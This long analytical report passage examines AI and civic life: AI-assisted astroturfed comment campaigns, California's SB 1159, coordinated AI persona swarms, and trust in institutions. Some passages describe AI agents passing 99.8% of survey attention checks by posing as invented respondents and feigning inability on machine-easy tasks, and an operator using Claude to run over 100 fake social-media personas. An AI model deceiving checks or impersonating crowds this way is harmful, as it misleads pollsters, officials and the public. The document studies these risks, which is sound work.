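A British service called Objector belongs in the top row. A couple in Kent built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a planning application near their home. It scans an application for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact, and writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee. A resident who uses it means what the letter says. Officials may still struggle, because each letter can raise a separate point of policy that they have to answer.

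*Astroturfing* is an organised campaign disguised as spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. The plainest form uses people's names without their agreement, but a campaign with willing supporters is also astroturfing if it hides the company that organised and paid for it. Astroturfing does not require AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. An investigation by New York's attorney general, summarised in the California Legislature's *AB 1736*, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Contractors hired by the broadband industry submitted more than 8.5 million, and one college student submitted millions more.

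Sending fake messages in bulk was therefore already easy before ChatGPT was released. Language models mainly add variety, and a lack of variety is one of the signs staff would use to identify fakes.

### The South Coast air quality vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. On 6 June 2025, its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

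Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though its agenda items usually attract only a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology also ran the report, under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He did not answer questions about who paid for the emails.

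Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff then contacted 172 of the named senders to check whether they had written. Five replied; two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

Five replies are too few to support 60%, or any other figure, as the share of comments that were fake. The share of the 172 people whose names were misused would be about 2% (3 people) if everyone who didn't reply had willingly sent a comment, and 99% (170 people) if none of them had. People whose names were misused might have been especially keen to reply, or might have deleted a puzzling email from an agency they had never contacted. The district said it could draw no definitive conclusion.

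Other evidence is also ambiguous. Several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, which could mean impersonation but might also happen when a platform sends mail for willing supporters. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. This suggests that whoever wrote the template was careless, but it is little evidence about whether the senders consented. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing. Seven of the nine replies were therefore denials, which makes it fairly clear that some people's names were used without their knowledge, though how many is still unknown.

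CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, also denies that the company used AI in this campaign, although he confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He says the firm contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. Twenty thousand messages would be a response rate of at most 4%, which is plausible for real recruitment. The recruitment remains unproven, because nobody outside the company has published a check of the consent records.

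As others repeated the story, their claims became stronger and less reliable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an official analysis of a bill that the case helped to inspire, describes "what appeared to be" 20,000 AI-generated comments. It also quotes a letter in which associations of cities and counties describe the three people who denied writing comments as "many".

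#### Did the emails change the result?

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink wrote that the platform "made the ultimate difference". However, nearly everyone who makes this claim has a motive to believe it. Klink and CiviClick sell such campaigns. The staff had lost a proposal they spent almost two years preparing, and the rules' supporters would rather believe they lost to fraud than to public opinion.

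The board was under plenty of other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned that he would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances and wiring. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), written by an observer who supported the rules, says the speakers on both sides seemed to be real people.

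If a tie counts as a defeat, two of the seven members who voted no would have had to vote yes for the rules to pass. Without the emails, two could have done so. Showing that they would have requires evidence about particular members, such as a member who supported the rules in April, then cited the public response in June and voted no. No such evidence has come out. The volume of emails, their route through CiviClick and the handful of denials are well established, but the emails' effect on the vote is a reasonable suspicion.

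#### Investigations and similar campaigns

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun, and none seems to have been announced since. The air district was considering a more "aggressive" check of the comments it already had and a secure portal for future ones.

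The officials' letter also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the evidence that people's names were misused is stronger. Ten people named as senders of emails against air-quality rules told the San Francisco Chronicle they had never sent them. The campaign used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. The Sierra Club (2026) adds that board members privately received dozens of emails requesting economic impact studies that the law already required the agency to do. Because the emails didn't appear in a public docket, the people named in them had little chance of noticing.

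In October, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that Chevron had helped fund the group accused of running the campaign. By then, regulators had recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, and the group claimed the recommendation as a victory. As in Los Angeles, the group's claim is weak evidence that the emails had any effect.

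Two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails from constituents supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents had not written them. CiviClick was involved in that campaign too. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) describes a similar effort on behalf of a media company. Most of the known cases concern energy, perhaps because environmental groups are looking for them there.

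### What California's new laws cover

Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, became law on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against it at any stage. Like most California laws signed this year, it should take effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text, which does three main things:

- It excludes AI systems and autonomous agents from the definition of a "person" or "member of the public" in the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rule-making and environmental review.
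- It forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted or appeared before a government agency.
- It lets people use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own contact with government, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

The Governor of California's announcement of the signing, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), summarises the law as requiring that comments at local meetings come from real people, not bots. The law itself is more permissive, and Dana's agent could still comment on Measure B for her. If it commented on every item before every council in the county, it would probably exceed ordinary participation, but the law sets no numerical limit, so courts or agencies will have to decide where the limit is.

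The definition of a person may change little, since no agency was treating AI systems as people, according to the committee's analysis. The ban on impersonation is more important, but it applies only if the impostor used AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the South Coast emails, even if every name on them had been misused.

Another new law, AB 1736, partly fills that gap. The California Assembly (2026) summarises it as barring companies that employ lobbyists from creating a false impression of public support, or from using someone's name without permission in messages to state officials. The ban applies whether or not they use AI. But the air district is a regional body, so the part about messages to state officials may not cover messages to its board.

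Enforcement will be difficult under either. SB 1159 lets agencies use the detection tools that another California law requires large AI developers to provide. According to the committee's analysis, that law covers audio, images and video, so the tools may not work on emails. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, feared that an agency could ignore an inconvenient person by calling them an AI. Oakland Privacy, the other registered opponent, noted that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, and that officials could hardly separate human comments from automated ones without investigating who sent them. The later amendments protect people who use AI honestly, but they don't give officials a reliable way to recognise those people.

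### Many accounts, one operator

Unlike comment campaigns, which target officials, an *AI swarm* targets everyone who reads a discussion. A swarm consists of many coordinated AI-run accounts that pose as separate people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, describes a swarm's agents as keeping lasting identities and memories, pursuing shared goals in varied words, and adapting to how people respond. They need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

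Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated messages on a schedule. Repetition pushed a post up the rankings but also exposed the network, because platforms look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Accounts in a swarm can support the same claim in different words and at different times. One might joke about Measure B in a football group while another asks worried questions about it in a parents' forum, and each can draw on its earlier conversations. The agents can also share what works, so a message that wins agreement in one place soon appears elsewhere in a different form.

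Schroeder and colleagues think the main danger is false consensus. People judge what is normal, and partly what is true, from what others seem to think. Imagine a newcomer who has no idea whether 60% of the town opposes Measure B or 60% supports it, and considers the two equally likely. If the people posting are a fair sample, each opposing post is 1.5 times as likely in the first town as in the second (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each supporting post counts equally the other way. The newcomer reads ten posts, eight against and two in favour:

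1.5⁸ ÷ 1.5² = 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4

Odds of 11.4 to 1 mean a 92% chance that the town opposes the measure. But if one operator wrote six of the eight opposing posts, the real residents are split two against two, and the newcomer should still put the chance at 50%. The six posts can mislead the newcomer without making any false statement about buses or taxes, because they falsely appear to come from six different people.

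The newcomer may then oppose the measure too, or keep quiet about supporting it, so the next reader sees one fewer genuine supporter. People who repeat the swarm's view add real voices to a crowd that was artificial at first. An official who reads the same forum or inbox draws the same conclusion as the newcomer.

#### Why the 2016 operation is a hard case for this argument

During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. A study by Eady and colleagues, which Schroeder and colleagues cite, found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Most of that exposure was among strong Republicans, who were unlikely to change their vote.

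Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour. People had to write the posts, so the operation was expensive and its operators were slow to learn from their mistakes. Agents could remove those constraints and, for example, join communities that the Russian accounts never reached. The operation may also have had aims other than changing votes, such as spreading distrust.

But labour may not have been the main constraint. Accounts like these compete with news outlets, politicians and friends for attention, and better writing doesn't guarantee a larger share of it. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant's hidden arguments barely moved its users' views, which is another reason for doubt. However, the experiment didn't test false consensus, because a private assistant can't pose as a crowd. Researchers still lack a realistic trial in which people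 meet several coordinated accounts over some weeks, and it would be hard to run one ethically.

*Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one of the closest documented cases. A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas on Facebook and X for paying clients, and had it decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. Nothing they posted went viral, but virality is the wrong test for a network built for slow, steady contact, and the report did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. The case has most of the features in the definition, though its scale was modest and people set the goals.

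Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms to depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money. The technical part of their claim is well supported, because the abilities they list exist and at least one operator has combined them, but the part about democracy is still a forecast. It seems most plausible for local or obscure questions, where six invented neighbours can outnumber the real ones who comment, and less plausible for a presidential election, where they would be lost among millions of posts.

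### AI respondents in opinion surveys

An official who no longer trusts emails or social media could commission a poll. Many polls recruit people online and pay them a small fee, which rewards anyone who can complete a large number of questionnaires. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether an AI agent could do so unnoticed.

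Westwood's agent received an invented person's details, such as age and education, and stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It matched its written replies to that person's level of education. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which pollsters include to catch people who click without reading. It also did well on checks that use tasks easy for a machine but hard for most people, by answering as if it could not do them.

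Adding between 10 and 52 such answers, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in seven major national polls before the 2024 election. Small numbers are enough because the races were close. Take a poll of 1,000 people on Measure B with 510 in favour and 490 against. Twenty-one fake opponents, costing about a dollar, put the no side ahead by 511 to 510. A careful pollster would have called the race a tie both times, since chance alone can move a poll of that size by three points. To cut support from 51% to 46%, an operator would need 109 fake answers, or nearly a tenth of the final sample:

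510 ÷ (1,000 + 109) ≈ 0.46

The computing is still cheap. Getting 109 accounts into the same poll would be harder, and the five cents doesn't cover that.

The study showed what an agent can do, but not how many agents are already answering surveys. Bad answers are an old problem in paid online panels. When the Pew Research Center asked people in one such panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. Simple checks can catch these people because careless answers tend to be absurd or inconsistent. An agent's answers are neither, so the same checks could make a poll contaminated by agents look more reliable than one answered only by people.

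Unintentional distortion may be more common than deliberate manipulation. A panel member might let an agent fill in questionnaires to collect the fee, with no wish to mislead anybody about Measure B. The agent's answers would resemble those of the digital twins described earlier, which are poor at telling individuals apart and tend towards safe guesses. A poll full of such answers might get the average roughly right but understate how strongly people disagree.

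### Random samples

A pollster can protect a survey by choosing the respondents instead of letting anyone take part. The usual method is to draw home addresses at random and invite people by post. Someone who receives an invitation can still hand the questionnaire to an AI agent, but an operator can't add a thousand invented people, because only people at the chosen addresses are invited. These surveys are slow and expensive and have low response rates, and a small city may not be able to pay for one before every vote.

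An agency can also use sampling to test comments it has already received. To estimate how many of 20,000 people actually wrote the comments submitted in their names, it would need about 100 replies from a random selection, which would give the share to within ten percentage points. At the South Coast response rate, though, it would have to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 replies, and the 97% who didn't answer could still differ from those who did. Telephoning or visiting a smaller number would probably work better. This also costs money, but people outside the sample wouldn't need an identity check, and the prospect of an audit might deter a campaign from falsely claiming people's consent.

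Time may be the tightest limit on officials' ability to review comments. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Cabaldon described cities of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. At one minute each, 30,000 comments would take 500 hours to read. Officials in a city that small can at least tell that most of the comments don't come from separate residents.

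### Identity checks and proof of personhood

Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Screening by style would be a mistake even if it identified AI text accurately, because it would reject a comment from an immigrant who used a chatbot to correct her English and accept a forgery that somebody typed by hand. An agency needs to know whether the named person exists and agreed to the message.

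The lightest check is to ask for a postcode or a fact that shows a stake in the issue. Planning consultants favour this because it collects little personal data. It would stop crude fakes, but a campaign with a database of names and addresses could fill in the postcode automatically. A stronger check is to send a confirmation request to contact details the agency already has. People whose names had been misused would then hear about it from the agency, whereas the Bay Area residents found out only when a journalist rang. But agencies hold such details for only some residents, and any contact details supplied with a message could belong to the campaign.

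Requiring official identification would stop most impersonation, but also some honest participation. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may depend on anonymity for their safety. In local politics, too, a tenant may not want to criticise a landlord who sits on the council, and a bus driver may not want her employer to read what she thinks of Measure B. Online commenting became common during the pandemic and brought in carers, shift workers and disabled people who rarely attend hearings. Each added step will probably deter some of them, while a professional campaign can hire someone to complete it.

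*Proof of personhood* is meant to avoid this conflict by showing that an account belongs to one distinct person without revealing who. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a version in which an issuer, such as a government office, checks once that somebody is a real person who doesn't already hold a credential. The person's device can then use the credential to produce a different code for each website or consultation. If someone comments twice on Measure B, both comments carry the same code and the council counts one person. That person's comment on a school closure would carry a different code, so nobody could link it to the comments on Measure B.

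Requiring a credential would work well against invented people, and reasonably well against stolen names, because a name alone would no longer be enough. It would not show that the holder wrote the comment or believes it. People can sell or lend a credential, thieves can hijack one, and an owner can give one to an agent and forget about it. A local council would also want proof of residence, which narrows down who the person might be. Anyone wrongly refused a credential would be shut out of every consultation that requires one. Several competing issuers would reduce that risk, but would let some people collect more than one credential.

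Verification can also be optional. A 2024 California bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1228* (2024), would have required large platforms to try to verify their influential users and label their accounts as authenticated or not, without removing anyone. A council could similarly report verified and unverified comments separately. Officials would then give unverified comments less weight when judging how many people hold a view, which seems fair as long as they still read those comments for their content. If an anonymous bus driver says the new timetable leaves no time to refuel, the council can check that without knowing who she is.

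The other half of the job is finding out how many residents want Measure B, and an inbox was never a good way to do that. People who write to councils have always been unusual, and organised groups have always written more than others. A council that needs an estimate of support would do better to ask a few hundred residents chosen at random, and to draw its questions from the comments.

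## Trust in institutions when agents stand in between

A council that surveys a random sample of residents about Measure B still needs the other residents to believe the result. AI could weaken that belief. People may doubt genuine recordings because any recording could be AI-generated, and politicians may exploit that doubt to dismiss true evidence. Citizens may also know institutions only through an agent's summaries, or trust the agent instead of the institutions.

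### When less trust is a loss

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or institution being trusted. Suppose the county's fiscal office has forecast costs accurately for years, while the transport department has overrun its last three budgets. A resident who becomes warier of the transport department has learned something, and democracy is no worse off, but one who becomes equally wary of both has lost a good source of information.

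A decline in trust is therefore harmful only when it is unwarranted. *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026) similarly distinguishes "constructive skepticism", a healthy response to a crowded information environment, from "destructive cynicism", which gets in the way of deliberation. Most surveys can't distinguish the two because they measure how much people trust a source, not whether the source deserves that trust.

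In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) separately measured people's *truth discrimination*, which is the ability to tell genuine news stories from false ones, and their *deception bias*, which is a general tendency to call stories false. Two readers can reject the same number of stories even if only one of them is rejecting the false ones.

### Genuine recordings that people take for fakes

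In March 2026, during the second week of the Iran war, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that some of the supposed evidence was fake, including an apparently AI-generated video of a man resembling him lying on rubble. But people also rejected real footage. After Netanyahu gave a press briefing by video, users shared a screenshot in which one hand seemed to have six fingers, and concluded that AI had generated the briefing. He then posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands. Sceptics replied that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024.

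Tuquero matched the café's beams and shelves to earlier footage, and the café posted its own pictures of the visit. A deepfake-detection company found no sign of manipulation. Two university researchers got mixed results but established that the date on the screen was in 2026. The evidence from outside the video was therefore at least as useful as the technical analysis. Few people will go to this much trouble. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it," the researcher Alberto Fittarelli said in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026).

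A county clerk who leaves residents a voice message about a changed polling place can offer far less evidence that it is genuine than a prime minister could. Residents will have more reason to question such messages as agents start to phone and write on people's behalf.

People can also reject a fake without recognizing it as one. In 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted an audio deepfake in which General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that people generally distrusted the post, but mostly because it conflicted with their political views. Many would presumably have rejected a genuine recording for the same reason.

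### Politicians who blame AI

The *liar's dividend* is the benefit of dismissing true evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in a discussion of deepfakes. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a black bag out of an upper window of the White House. An official told TIME that a contractor had been doing "regular maintenance". Hours later, President Trump said that the video was "probably AI-generated" and that the windows couldn't open, as Bennett (2025) reported in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI", according to Sentinel Colorado's *Artificial intelligence, apparently, is the new “fake news”*. The same excuse could be used to dismiss a more important video.

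*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested how well politicians can excuse a scandal by calling a true story false, in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read about or watched real offensive remarks by a former politician. The politician then either gave no response or claimed the story was false. Some versions of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others accused political opponents of a smear.

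The two versions raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations when the story was reported in writing. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. In the fifth, 44% of those who saw no denial believed that the politician had made the remarks, compared with about 36% of those who saw one. The excuse worked better than an apology, but it wasn't clearly better than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. Part of the dividend may therefore come from simply denying the story, which politicians could do long before AI. A further experiment by the same team found that a fact-check can eliminate the gain.

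The excuse raised support in only one of four tests involving video. But these tests took place in 2021 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much rarer. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) tested the excuse again in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, mostly students. Participants saw real footage of an American politician slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

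This result is compatible with the earlier one because Schiff and colleagues compared the excuse with silence rather than with an apology. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so it probably lowers ratings by itself. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that people thinking the video was fake accounted for 0.2 of the 1.2-point difference, or about a sixth. Their experiment is good evidence that a false deepfake claim can make people doubt a real video, but weaker evidence that this doubt is what protects the politician's ratings.

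In court, claiming that real evidence is fake can help a defendant even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who says that someone cloned his voice in a video of him giving an unlawful order. The judges may reject the claim, but the prosecution may first have to spend time and money proving the video is authentic.

None of these experiments involved agents, but agents could provide another excuse. A council member caught promising a bus contract to a relative by email could say that an agent sent the message without approval. Unlike most deepfake claims, this one might well be true, and outsiders could hardly check it without the agent's records.

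### Institutions seen only in summary

Institutions show that they are trustworthy partly by giving their reasons, admitting uncertainty and correcting their mistakes, all of which a summary can easily leave out. If an agent reports only the top figure of the county's $8 million to $14 million estimate for Measure B, and the buses then cost $9 million a year, its user may conclude that the county exaggerated, although the estimate was sound. A clear and confident summary can also make a careless report look better than it is.

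New York City's official chatbot gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law, according to an NBC New York report cited in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026). A business owner who followed the advice would have had good reason to blame the city, which ran the chatbot. When a private company's agent makes the same mistake, people may blame the city even though it did nothing wrong.

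Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) argue in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* that language models have a deeper problem with institutions. A judge's ruling and a forum post about sentencing may use similar words, but only the ruling is binding. Because a model learns from both by predicting the next piece of text, it may reproduce a judge's style without keeping track of the judge's authority. If so, an agent might present a binding decision as one opinion among several.

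One study looked for this problem in the internal activity of three small models by measuring how strongly each model's default processing lined up with various concepts. In Llama 2, honesty scored 0.707 and civic role scored −0.047. But these scores don't measure whether a model's summary of a ruling would mislead a reader. The models are also old, and much larger ones may do better.

Some readers do check the original. The Reuters Institute found that 51% of people who click through from chatbots to news sites do so for more detail, compared with 59% of those who click through from search engines. Those coming from chatbots are more likely to want to verify a story or learn about its source. A link can therefore help people judge a newspaper for themselves, provided that they follow it and the newspaper survives the loss of readers who don't.

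### Trusting the agent instead

Grok told people who asked about Netanyahu's café video that the video was a deepfake and that "nothing like this real event exists", according to IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*. BOOM, a fact-checking site, says the video "spectacularly backfired", partly because of Grok's answer. Anyone who relied on that answer trusted a chatbot that was wrong over a government and several news organisations. It was reasonable to want a second opinion, because governments do lie about their leaders' health, but Grok's answer was less reliable than the government's account.

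Experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) suggest that chatbots' verdicts on news headlines affect people's trust in those headlines. When a chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust in it rose by an average of 0.93 points in the first study and 1.09 in the second. Wrong verdicts also changed trust, with small to medium effects. When the chatbot said it couldn't verify a true headline, trust fell by 0.63 points in the first study but rose by 0.19 in the second. A chatbot that admits uncertainty may therefore make people doubt accurate news, though the evidence is inconsistent.

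Surveys don't show a general transfer of trust to chatbots so far. In Shin's October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans, 37% trusted traditional media for political information at least most of the time, 20% trusted social media and 12% trusted chatbots. More than half almost never trusted chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else. Using chatbots may increase trust in them, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to start using them.

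If trust moves to agents, it also moves to their providers. A court publishes its reasons, and a higher court can overturn its decision, but a provider can change an agent's instructions overnight without telling anyone. Users therefore need an independent way to find out whether the agent still deserves their trust.

### What campaigns lose by using AI

Political campaigns can also lose trust when they use AI to contact people. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, ran the same experiment with 1,800 people in the UK in February and 1,800 in the US in March. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The description varied in whether they would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and in whether the stated aim was to inform or to persuade.

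The table shows how the average answer changed on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Chatbot instead of human (US, UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58, −0.55 | −0.50, −0.57 |
| Outreach has a positive impact | −0.44, −0.31 | −0.30, −0.31 |
| Outreach threatens my freedom | +0.19, +0.27 | +0.87, +0.79 |
| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38, +0.50 | +0.42, +0.56 |
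| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55, +0.48 | +0.38, +0.40 |
| Willing to take part | no clear effect in either | no clear effect, −0.23 |

The damage to the organisation's reputation was about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, larger than the damage from openly trying to persuade people. Yet participants were no less willing to talk to a chatbot than to a human, though willingness was already low and had limited room to fall. A campaign that counted only conversations would therefore miss the damage to its reputation.

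The penalties for persuasion and for using AI added up in the US and partly overlapped in the UK, whereas Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected each to make the other worse. The penalty for using AI was often largest when the campaign only wanted to inform people. A neutral purpose may therefore not be enough to make civic groups' chatbots welcome, though the informational outreach in this study still came from a campaign on the other side of the issue.

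Participants only read descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react to a real conversation. It also measured views of the campaign responsible, not of elections or government. The penalty isn't necessarily warranted, because a campaign can use a chatbot to give accurate information. If voters penalise campaigns that disclose their use of AI, some campaigns will be tempted to hide it, and people who find out will have better reason to distrust them.

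### Does using AI lower trust in institutions?

No study has yet shown that using AI agents lowers people's trust in government, courts, elections or the press. The closest experiments are about false claims that something real is fake, and neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that these claims generally reduced trust in the media. In the German experiment, people who thought a real video was fake trusted the media slightly less (a correlation of −0.20), but this may be because people who already distrusted the media were quicker to suspect a fake.

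TNW (2026), summarising Pew data, reports that Americans are adopting AI faster than they are gaining confidence in the institutions meant to govern it. Both trends could be real without one causing the other. The Reuters Institute found that asking chatbots to evaluate news sources is a relatively common use in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. This is consistent with people turning to chatbots because they already distrust the news.

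Researchers have better data on social media than on agents. *Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust*, by Borukhson, Fegert and Lorenz-Spreen, uses 20 survey waves from the US and Germany to study how media use relates to trust in government over time. It notes that earlier studies linked getting news from social media with lower trust in institutions. A similar panel on agent use would help establish whether AI use or distrust comes first. An experiment would provide stronger evidence if it randomly gave some people an agent for several months and then tested whether they could still tell reliable institutions from unreliable ones.

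Much of today's distrust has causes that predate chatbots. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a study in which Valgarðsson and colleagues used data from 1958 to 2019 to examine whether there was a crisis of political trust. Rising inequality strongly predicts democratic backsliding, and people whose living standards have stalled may reasonably doubt the governments that promised to raise them. Institutions also lose trust through their own conduct. In a survey of 26 countries reported by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 70% of respondents thought media owners had undue influence over the news, and 70% thought the same of governments and politicians.

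Polarisation explains some patterns in trust that AI use can't. In Shin's survey, more than half of Democrats trusted traditional media, compared with roughly a quarter of Republicans. Yet similar shares of Democrats (19%) and Republicans (22%) had got political information from a chatbot in the past week. Chatbots can't explain such a large gap unless they affect the two groups very differently. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats' and Republicans' trust in federal agencies moved in opposite directions, which also looks much more like a reaction to who is in power than to technology.

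These causes don't rule out an effect of AI. Ceresa and Ceresa argue that public institutions had already lost much of their role in people's lives before AI arrived, and that AI makes the loss worse. This is plausible, but researchers would have to separate any harm from AI from the decline already under way.

### Harm done by the alarm itself

Warnings about AI can also create distrust. In a randomized experiment with 897 Canadian adults, Tulin and colleagues showed some participants videos about how ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made people more likely to call news stories false, but no better at telling false stories from genuine ones.

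This matters because most news is genuine. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 stories, of which 50 are fake. At first, the reader rejects 95 of the 950 genuine stories and catches 30 of the 50 fakes. After a warning makes the reader more suspicious of everything, these numbers rise to 190 genuine stories rejected and 38 fakes caught.

| | Genuine stories rejected, out of 950 | Fakes caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
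| Before the warning | 95 | 30 |
| After the warning | 190 | 38 |

The warning leads the reader to reject eight more fakes, but also 95 more genuine stories. The reader is about as good as before at telling the two apart, and only needs less suspicion to reject a story.

Alarm about AI may also make people less accepting of organisations that use it openly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people who saw AI as riskier reacted more negatively to organisations that used it for outreach. They didn't vary people's fears experimentally, so something else about these people could explain the difference. A politician who keeps telling supporters that AI is manipulating the other side's voters may give them a reason to discount those voters' opinions, whether or not any manipulation has occurred.

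Giving no warnings would leave people exposed to fakes, so it is probably better to make warnings more specific. The videos in the Canadian experiment gave no concrete tips for spotting AI-generated content. A useful warning would help people work out which stories to doubt, and researchers should test it on genuine news as well as fakes. A meta-analysis cited by Tulin and colleagues found that people are already better at recognising false news than true news, so they may need more help with true news.

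### Services that are easier to use

Agents could also raise trust. Someone who has given up on a housing application because of its forms might finish it with an agent's help and think better of the council. An agent could explain a court letter in plain language, find the right office or remind its user of an appeal deadline. People who find officials intimidating might benefit most. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found a small sign of this in the UK, where people who tend to avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to a chatbot than to a human. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the US.

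It is less certain that the institution will get the credit. If a private agent turns a confusing council form into three simple questions, its user may thank the agent and still think the council is hopeless. The council could offer its own agent instead, but it would have to choose which sources the agent may use. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* describes this as a trade-off between coverage and trust. An agent limited to approved documents will leave more questions unanswered, while one that searches the whole web may give answers the council can't vouch for.

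Convenience can also produce trust that an institution hasn't earned. A resident who gets a bus pass in five minutes has good evidence that the application system works, but hardly any evidence that the transport department will stay within its next budget.
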